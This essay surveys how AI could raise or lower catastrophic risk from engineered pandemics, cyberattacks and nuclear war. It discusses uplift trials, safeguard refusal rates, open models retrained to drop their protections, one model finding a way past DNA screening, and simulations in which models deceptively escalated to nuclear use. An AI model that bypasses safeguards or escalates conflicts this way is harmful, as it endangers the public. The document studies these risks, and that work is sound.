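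Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their revised model withstands Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft. Technology now raises the hazard directly, and the hazard still rises and then falls. This answers his complaint about consumption, but the new model assumes that a society can always lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. Thorstad questions whether money can always buy safety from new technologies.

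They largely concede his point about governments, since bad policy could weaken or reverse their result. But they add that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefits of growth. It might well be both, because two rival states could keep building dangerous weapons however rich their citizens became, each fearing that it would fall behind.

### Speeding up the defences

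All these models treat the overall speed of progress as the main choice, but people can also change the order of inventions. In 2002 Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach he called differential technological development. In Aschenbrenner's formula, this means making safety grow faster relative to consumption.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a related idea, defensive acceleration (d/acc), in *My techno-optimism* (2023). D/acc favours inventions that help people protect themselves without handing more power to a central authority. Examples include cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools for checking whether a claim is true. Buterin wants as much safety as possible without the far-reaching surveillance and stronger global government that Bostrom had considered as ways to survive a black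 ball.

Technologies are often hard to classify as defensive or offensive. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a nuclear state with an effective missile shield could attack without fearing retaliation. Rivals who feared this might strike before the shield was ready.

Forethought applies differential development to AI and recommends three classes of tools. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers, help people see a danger coming and decide what to do. Coordination tools include the automated negotiators and treaty inspectors described earlier. The third class targets particular risks, for example by protecting powerful AI models from theft. Coordination tools could also be dangerous, since a small group could use them to seize power, or states could use them to make binding threats.

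Markets will probably produce most of these tools eventually, so a deliberate effort might bring them forward by only a few months, or by a year or more where there is little commercial demand. But even a few months can determine whether a defence arrives before the danger it counters. Suppose AI will be able to find a new kind of attack in 12 months and the matching defence in 14, leaving the world exposed for two months. Speeding up the defence by three months would make it available a month before the attack.

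Developers can speed up a tool's development by collecting specialised training data, building tests of its performance or giving it more computing power. They can also prepare users in advance, so that a government agency does not spend a year approving a system that became available in a week. Forethought points out that one group can often do such work alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually requires many groups to agree. However, developing a defence early only helps if people use it.

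### Does aligned AI still find dangerous knowledge?

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that superintelligence would be dangerous even under full human control, because a deep understanding of nature is useful for both building and destroying. Quantum mechanics made semiconductors and much of modern materials science possible, but also helped physicists build nuclear weapons. An AI that was extremely good at discovering useful truths would also discover harmful ones.

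An aligned AI could refuse to share dangerous discoveries. Nielsen doubts that this protection would last, because armed forces and some open-source developers will want systems with fewer restrictions, and they can build them by adapting the techniques that companies use to make AI safe. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model much more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

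Nielsen also thinks that alignment research brings superintelligence closer. One alignment technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This training made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start a heavily funded race to build stronger systems. He fears that many alignment researchers at the leading companies have made human extinction more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

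Nielsen's argument is strongest for weapons that require little besides knowledge. In one of his own examples, the American weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a nuclear bomb, and McPhee's book prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because fissile material is so hard to get. Controls on materials and equipment can therefore work even after the knowledge has spread. Nielsen does not deny that alignment can reduce the risk of AI escaping control, but he wants more effort to go into governance and defences outside the AI companies, and sees differential technological development and d/acc as attempts to do this.

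### Attack and defence in computer security

Computer security is a useful test of these arguments because attackers and defenders both already use AI. A system that can find a flaw in a program can help criminals exploit it or developers fix it.

Encryption shows how slow the defence can be. If AI helped someone find a way to break a widely used encryption method, banks, governments and hospitals would need years to replace it. A researcher who published the discovery would at least warn them, but a hostile intelligence service would probably keep it secret and read their messages in the meantime.

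Flaws in ordinary programs are easier to repair. Once developers know about a flaw, they can often write a fix quickly, but every organisation that runs the program has to install it. Attackers can compare the program before and after the fix to find the flaw, then break into systems whose owners have not yet updated them.

If AI speeds up that comparison more than it speeds up installation, publishing a fix becomes riskier, even when defenders found the flaw first. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a larger version of this problem, in which technology speeds up more than the people who must respond to it. In the long run, software developers could gain the advantage over attackers by using AI to remove flaws before they release a program.

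Software is a favourable case for defenders because a fix is almost free to copy and can be sent around the world in seconds. Protection against a new pathogen or a drone swarm has to be manufactured and physically delivered. Where an attack mainly needs knowledge and the defence needs mass production, faster science will probably bring the danger first unless people start building the defence early.

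## Does AI make a pandemic catastrophe more or less likely?

AI can raise the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic in two ways. Chatbots can teach laboratory biology to people who never studied it, which increases the number of people able to do harm. Biological design tools, which learn from genetic sequences and protein structures instead of ordinary text, could help experts make a pathogen worse than any in nature. AI also helps the people who screen DNA orders, watch for new viruses and develop vaccines. There is more evidence about chatbots than about these other uses because researchers have tested chatbots with volunteers.

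### Chatbots and biology tests

One of the most common measures of a model's practical knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Its 322 questions, some with images, are about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists several statements, and a correct answer selects all the true ones and no others. The answers are not supposed to be available online, according to the research group Epoch AI. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent in early 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

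A model's own test score doesn't measure how much it helps a novice, because the novice has to know what to ask it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer. Some could use several leading models from 2025, and others had only the ordinary internet. AI raised average accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

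On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it. Experts without AI scored 22.2 percent, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On a test of general molecular biology, experts still outscored novices with AI. AI made no clear difference on a long virology problem when everyone had been given the key scientific paper, which suggests that much of its value lay in finding information. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. About 90 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had caused them difficulty.

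The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar effect on written plans. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

### Why good advice may not lead to success at the bench

In the largest public trial of AI assistance with laboratory work, however, AI did not raise the share of novices who finished all three core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in 2025 trying to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to use leading language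 models as well as the internet. Only 4 of those 77 finished all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent).

The trial could not rule out that AI helped, because so few people succeeded that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In the group with AI, 69 percent grew cells successfully, against 55 percent in the other group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

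An AI model's high test score need not mean that a novice using it will succeed in the lab. Experts write the test questions with precise terms and the relevant details, whereas a novice may leave out something important or fail to notice a wrong answer. Some skills, such as keeping samples sterile or judging whether cells look healthy, are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Long procedures also leave more chances for error. Someone with a 90 percent chance of getting each of 20 steps right would get through all of them only about 12 percent of the time.

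The participants lacked hands-on skill, but they also had bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that the models had frequently been wrong. The original analysis implied that 56 people with AI had chosen the right materials for assembling DNA, and that only 12 of them, or 21 percent, then succeeded at the bench. But only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift.

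Inexperience may also be a weaker barrier than the trial suggests. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Robots could replace some of those skills. In three experiments reported in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory robot running code from an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly every time, though a person prepared the equipment and passed error messages back to the model. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that novices in the UK institute's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. The institute has said it hopes to publish more of those results, which would allow a proper comparison with the public trial.

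### Assessments of the latest models

SecureBio tested a newer OpenAI model in mid-2026 and reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model scored above every human expert on all four knowledge tests. SecureBio's scientists found that it meaningfully helped experts with work that could have both peaceful and harmful uses, but that the experts still had to supply the judgement. With its safeguards in place, the model refused 66 percent of high-risk requests, whereas the best systems refuse over 90 percent.

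OpenAI asked two leading pandemic scientists to question a version of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that had no safeguards. They used simple, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. According to the OpenAI document quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the scientists found the model weak at devising new biological threats. This result is mildly reassuring about novices, but we can infer little from it about what a determined specialist could get from the same model.

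In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the company did not see these cases as signs of an imminent attack. It was more concerned that people linked to hostile states routinely got around its access controls. Such people may already have laboratories and trained staff, so trials with novices are a poor guide to how much AI helps them. *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) points out that anyone without these resources still has to obtain DNA, equipment and a place to work.

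### Biological design tools

A novice with a chatbot would most likely try to copy an existing pathogen, but AI design tools could help experts create new ones. Researchers from six universities warned in 2026 that current tools can design new outer shells for viruses, forecast how pathogens will evolve and produce genetic sequences that screening software misses. They also complained that developers often release such tools without basic safety assessments. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus not found in nature.

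To cause a pandemic, a working virus would also have to spread easily between people, and AI models cannot learn to predict this without data linking viral genes to such traits. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the nonprofit security organisation NTI, describes data as a critical bottleneck for biological AI in general. This shortage slows medical research but also provides some protection. Restricting access to the small amount of data on what makes viruses more transmissible could preserve much of that protection while leaving most biological data open.

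The distinction between chatbots and design tools is becoming less clear. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that AI agents can now run some design tools by themselves, so users need less expertise. Experts can use the same agents to try far more designs than before. A single system could therefore increase both the number of people able to cause harm and the amount of harm the most skilled of them could do.

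### Which defensive steps can AI shorten?

Most people who wanted to build a virus from its published genome would have to buy DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genomes of known pathogens and check who the customer is. AI can help staff dismiss false alarms faster. It can also predict what a sequence does, which may catch a dangerous protein even if someone has changed its sequence to disguise it. But AI can also help attackers evade screening. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol usually found a known way past one commercial screening program, although SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient in practice. AI also does nothing about companies that don't screen orders. In October 2026, Panjabi wrote that a US Senate bill on screening had not advanced since January.

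Detecting an unknown pathogen in wastewater means sorting through huge numbers of genetic fragments, many from microbes that nobody has catalogued. AI can learn what normal samples look like and pick out fragments that resemble a human virus or show signs of genetic engineering. That shortens the analysis, but people still have to collect, transport and sequence the samples, and governments have to act on the alarm. If infections double every three days, an outbreak detected nine days earlier will have infected only an eighth as many people.

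Designing a vaccine has often taken less time than the other steps needed to make it available. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine about two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. AI that designed the same vaccine in an hour would have saved about two days out of eleven months. It could save more time if scientists used it before an outbreak to design vaccines against whole families of viruses. It could also help more with antiviral drugs, because finding a molecule that is both effective and safe can take years.

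Vaccine trials take time because researchers have to wait to see whether vaccinated people fall ill less often and whether side effects appear. AI can help choose candidates that are less likely to fail, but it can't make people's immune systems respond sooner. Manufacturing and distribution take more time. By the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccines became available, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

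### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts to estimate the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table gives the experts' median answers.

| Situation | Chance in 2028 |
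|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and DNA orders | 0.4% |

Over a decade, a constant risk of 0.3 percent a year would add up to about 3 percent, and 1.5 percent a year to about 14 percent. The experts thought the safeguards would remove almost 90 percent of the risk that AI had added. Twenty-two forecasters with strong track records gave similar answers about how AI would change the risk.

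Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. SecureBio and the institute found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would therefore imply a risk of about 1.5 percent a year.

A later survey produced a lower figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts how likely a similar outbreak was, this time also counting any that caused $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent. Respondents had expected 27 percent of the novices with AI to complete the core laboratory tasks, and after they learned that only 5.2 percent had, their median fell to 0.2 percent. It would rise to 0.7 percent if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Respondents seem to have trusted laboratory results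 more than test scores, which is sensible, although that trial used models from 2025.

All these numbers are uncertain. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The safeguards in the institute's hopeful scenario are also stronger than those that exist. The institute assumed that developers would keep the most capable models closed, so that nobody could download one and remove its protections, and that the law would require DNA companies to screen their orders. UK AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, and reported that open models were only four to eight months behind closed ones.

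### Does biology favour the attacker?

Many biosecurity researchers think attackers have an advantage over defenders in biology. A pathogen replicates and spreads through the people it infects, so one release might be enough to cause a pandemic. Defenders then have to identify the pathogen, develop a vaccine and deliver billions of doses. An attacker can also choose from many pathogens, and nobody can stockpile vaccines against all of them.

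The main reply is that some defences, like wastewater sequencing, work without anyone knowing which pathogen is coming. Ventilation, air filters and well-fitting masks remove or block airborne particles whatever virus they contain, and a designer cannot easily change a virus to get around them. Their effects also multiply:

*R = R₀ × (1 − a) × (1 − m)*

Here *R₀* is the average number of people each case infects without any protection, *a* is the share of infections that cleaner air prevents, and *m* is the share of the remaining infections that masks prevent. If *R₀* is 3 and *a* and *m* are both one half, *R* is 0.75 and the outbreak shrinks. For an extremely contagious virus with an *R₀* of 8, *R* would be 2. The outbreak would still grow, but more slowly, which would give people more time to make a vaccine.

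This reply shows that the attacker's advantage isn't permanent, but its claim of protection against any pathogen is too strong. Filters do little against diseases that spread by touch, food or insects. People take masks off to eat, and many infections happen at home. Equipping millions of buildings would take years, and AI can't do much to speed up that work. But governments could begin buying the equipment long before AI makes an attack easier, which makes it a good candidate for differential technological development. Until they do, biology probably favours the attacker.

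### Epidemics and human survival

The forecasts above are about epidemics, not human extinction. Covid-19 killed at least 7 million people, 70 times the forecasters' threshold, and civilisation was never close to collapse. A global catastrophe that killed 10 percent of humanity would kill about 800 million people. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which both experts and skilled forecasters thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. They answered shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

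Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 this century, is hard to reconcile with the forecasts of smaller epidemics. At 0.3 percent a year, a century would bring 0.3 human-caused epidemics on average, so Ord's estimate would require about one in nine of them to be an existential catastrophe. No past epidemic has come close to being one. His estimate is plausible only if the yearly risk rises substantially or engineered pathogens become far worse than natural ones.

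Killing everyone would be extremely difficult. A pathogen would have to reach remote islands, ships at sea and any prepared refuges, and kill even people with unusual immune systems. A disease that kills quickly also has less time to spread. An attacker might get around some of these obstacles by releasing several pathogens at once, or one that spread widely before anyone felt ill. A pandemic that left survivors could still do lasting damage if so many essential workers died or stayed at home that food and power supplies failed.

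Chatbots probably affect the number of epidemics more than design tools do, because they help more people copy the kinds of pathogen that humanity has already survived. Design tools matter more for human survival, since only a new kind of pathogen seems at all likely to kill nearly everyone. State weapons programmes are probably best able to build one, and they might want it as a deterrent and then lose control of it. Most of the evidence on uplift comes from trials with novices, so it has almost no bearing on this danger.

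AI very probably lowers the risk from natural pandemics, because it helps with detection and treatment and there is no attacker for it to assist. It probably raises the risk of human-caused epidemics somewhat over the next few years, because chatbots are already available and most broad defences are not. Whether it raises the risk of extinction depends mainly on how capable design tools become and who can use them, and the present evidence doesn't settle either question.

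## Does AI make nuclear war more or less likely?

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the materials for making them are hard to get, so AI that teaches nuclear physics adds little to the risk of nuclear war. AI matters more through its effect on deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by making its consequences unacceptable to the attacker. Between nuclear powers, deterrence depends on second-strike forces, weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could devastate the attacker. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, submarines that can stay hidden for months, and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. As long as both sides have such forces, striking first would be suicidal. AI could still lead to war by helping convince a government that it was under attack when it wasn't,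 or that it could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once.

### False alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He thought the Americans would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

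Petrov's distrust made statistical sense, because real attacks are so rare that even an accurate system will produce mostly false alarms. The chance that an alarm is right is

*P(attack, given an alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)*

Here *p* is the share of suspicious signals that come from a real attack, *d* is the share of real attacks that the system detects, and *f* is the share of harmless signals that set off an alarm. Suppose *p* is 1 in 100,000, *d* is 99 percent and *f* is 1 in 1,000. Out of 10 million signals, 100 would come from real attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about 1 percent of alarms would be correct. If *f* fell to 1 in 100,000, there would be only about 100 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would be correct. Raising *d* to 100 percent while *f* stayed at 1 in 1,000 would leave the share of correct alarms at about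 1 percent.

AI could therefore help most by filtering out false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or detect a faulty sensor.

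Developers will struggle to prove that such a filter works in a real crisis. They have no recordings of a nuclear attack to train it on, and their tests may miss unusual events like the 1983 reflections. Officers might also trust the remaining alarms more. Even so, cutting false alarms a hundredfold would reduce the danger unless leaders became a hundred times more likely to act on each one. Tension also makes alarms more believable. If officers thought that 1 in 1,000 signals was a real attack, they would expect an alarm from the original system to be right about half the time.

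A separate sensor is a valuable check. If radar had the same error rates as the satellites in the example, and its errors were independent of theirs, an alarm from both would be right about 91 percent of the time. An AI system that combined the two sets of data could weaken this check by misreading both in the same way.

### Advice to leaders

AI can also mislead governments through ordinary intelligence work. During the 2026 war with Iran, AI helped produce a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the US military, which began planning a response (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). US forces nearly intercepted and boarded the ship, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Boarding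 it would have been a long way from nuclear war, but could have started a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

An AI system could make a nuclear strike more likely through the options it presents, even if every fact it supplies is correct. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran. Participants could support continuing the war or ending it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent when it would kill 2 million. When people saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 percent, but total support for a strike rose to 40 percent. These results suggest that the choice of options can influence a decision, although the survey did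 not involve AI and its participants were not presidents or generals.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to follow AI advice they disagree with, and that authoritarian rulers are especially unlikely to give up control. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that governments will hand the launch decision to AI. It is less reassuring about the risk that AI will give leaders advice they already want to hear, or a summary with errors they have no time to find.

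### Simulated crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested how language models behave when put in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models, which are now obsolete, tended to escalate conflicts, occasionally as far as using nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which newer models led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action had changed. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level of escalation.

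| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising alert levels, in 95 percent of games. AI Frontiers repeats a claim that misreports this figure as how often the models reached for the nuclear trigger. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

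GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. A model that seems cautious in one test may therefore be reckless in another. Payne admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because no scenario was run both with and without one.

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have been more restrained. He summarises a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario. But we can learn little from either study about the chance of a real war. The models in Payne's tournament may have been playing a character in a game, because the games had winners and losers and his instructions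 gave the leaders personalities, including one with a high tolerance for risk. He also cast the models as heads of state, whereas the more realistic danger is that a human leader takes a model's advice. To measure that danger, researchers would have to give AI advice to some experienced officials and not others, then compare their choices.

### Less time to decide

Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a warning of nuclear attack and choose a response. AI Frontiers argues that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which use AI to adjust their flight, could cut this to less than ten minutes because they get much closer to their targets before anyone detects them. Under such pressure, people tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, US officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first days but had time to reject them.

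AI could restore some of this time. If it cut the analysis of a warning from six minutes to one, leaders with a ten-minute window would have nine minutes to think instead of four. Removing the need for a quick decision is safer. Some states plan to launch on warning, firing their missiles before the incoming ones land. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait to find out whether the attack is real. Shorter warning times are therefore most dangerous when leaders doubt that their second-strike forces would survive, and AI could give them new reasons to doubt this.

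### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its weapons at once. Suppose the rival has 300 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all 300 is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9 percent raises the chance of destroying all of them to only about 74 percent. A single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

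AI could help an attacker find submarines and missile trucks by combining faint signals from many sources. A submarine makes some noise, its steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and its movement may leave a slight wake that radar satellites can detect. For missile trucks, AI could search satellite images and intercepted signals much faster than human analysts. Even a truck's approximate location would help, because the attacker would need fewer warheads to bombard a smaller area.

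Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, and in detail to 80,000 Hours, that deterrence would probably survive advances in AI. Submarines are hard to find because the oceans are vast and increasingly noisy, and seawater blocks radar. Defenders can jam sensors, play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, hide missile trucks under netting, and build decoys. Many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced AI. An attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation, so a president would have to risk the country on an untested system.

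Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve deception more than detection. If so, AI would help preserve deterrence by making attackers less sure of what they had found.

### Could an AI lead end mutual deterrence?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the opposing case. It argues that cost has protected second-strike forces more than physics has. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, defending is more expensive than attacking. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the missile's stayed the same, the defender would have the advantage. By the mid-2030s, the paper argues, a country with a large AI lead might be able to afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites,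 fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also destroy silos with much smaller warheads, reducing the death toll from millions to tens of thousands and perhaps making leaders more willing to strike.

The tenfold saving is the weakest part of this argument. Pimpale supports it with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 percent. If AI removed both costs entirely, total spending would fall by between half and about two-thirds. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper manufacturing and components. Pimpale expects those savings because suppliers spend heavily on design and testing. For example, a device that helps a satellite orient itself can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.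 Even with these savings, interceptors would have to compete on cost with cheap decoys as well as expensive missiles.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that the speed of AI progress is the more serious problem for their argument, which assumes that states can respond as the technology improves. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites or sensors, but they might not notice that AI had suddenly become better at analysing intelligence the other side already had. A very fast advance could then let a state find most of a rival's forces before the rival knew it had to hide them better. Even then, Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a successful disarming strike is unlikely, because military bureaucracies would still need time to test and adopt the new methods.

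Strategists also disagree about whether a disarming strike has to be perfect to be worthwhile. Many academics think destroying 90 percent of Russia's weapons would be pointless, since the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. US policy has long put more value on limiting damage, because losing two cities would be far less terrible than losing twenty. On that view, AI could make leaders more willing to take risks well before it made a disarming strike reliable.

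### Cyberattack on command systems

An attacker might not need to find every weapon if it could stop the order to retaliate. The US nuclear command system consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and communication links. AI that finds software flaws could help an attacker disable some of these systems or delay an order while its missiles were in flight.

Winter-Levy thinks AI is more likely to threaten command systems through hacking than by helping an attacker find command posts, since the deepest bunkers could survive a direct nuclear hit. He also considers hacking the most uncertain threat to these systems. Governments use separate networks and different software so that one flaw won't disable everything, and they can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Some forces can also retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime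 minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

Such arrangements make a disarming attack less attractive, but some increase the risk of an accidental launch. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may authorize more officers to fire. Finding hostile software in a command network could also cause panic, because the government might not know whether the intruder was spying or preparing an attack.

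### Fear of a rival's lead

A state might strike first because it expects to be helpless later. According to Perry World House, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could push states towards preventive attacks. Their proposed alternative, "mutually assured AI malfunction", depends on states being able to sabotage one another's most threatening AI projects. Pimpale warns that this would work only early in the race, and that bombing data centres would probably start a war.

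Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that outperforms people at most work. If AGI threatens deterrence, they argue, other states will take dangerous risks to preserve their ability to strike back, whoever is winning.

History gives some reason to doubt that fear alone would cause a nuclear attack. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, partly because its leaders did not want to start another war. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads, compared with 3,700 American ones. Winter-Levy also points out that leaders can picture nuclear war much more easily than life under a rival's AI supremacy.

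Fear of a rival's AI can do harm even if it doesn't provoke a deliberate first strike. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more bombers than the United States, and then far more missiles, and these beliefs fed the arms race. AI capabilities are harder to estimate than missile numbers, so similar mistakes seem likely. A state that overestimates a rival's AI may build more warheads, put its forces on higher alert or adopt launch on warning.

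### What human control covers

*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI were not a priority for the US military in mid-2026. The Pentagon was adopting AI mainly for planning, intelligence, conventional operations and office work, but also to protect nuclear command networks from hackers. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help* reports that the Air Force wanted a single AI interface to the approximately 60 disconnected systems that hold maintenance records for its Minuteman III missiles. There is much less public information about Russia and China.

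In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar commitments from Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. These commitments are worth having, but governments have not agreed on definitions or ways to enforce them.

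The US-China statement is also narrow. Lin (2025) divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, monitoring threats, planning, deciding and carrying out decisions. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but places no explicit limit on AI that detects threats, chooses targets or drafts the president's options. Britain, France and the United States went further in 2022 by promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing such decisions. But "involvement" could mean little more than an officer approving an AI-written summary.

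The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that keeping "a human in the loop" is not enough, because a leader may formally make the decision but depend on AI for the evidence, or have so little time that ignoring the AI seems impossible. Slovic and Lin add that people can misjudge even accurate evidence. In their example, AI correctly detects that missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes this as possible preparation for something worse.

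Petrov was useful as a human in the loop because he had his own reasons to doubt the computer and could check its warning against radar. An officer who sees only one AI system's combined assessment might have neither advantage. Governments can preserve both by keeping some sensors separate from the AI and training officers to question it. AI could also help governments verify treaties and communicate in a crisis.

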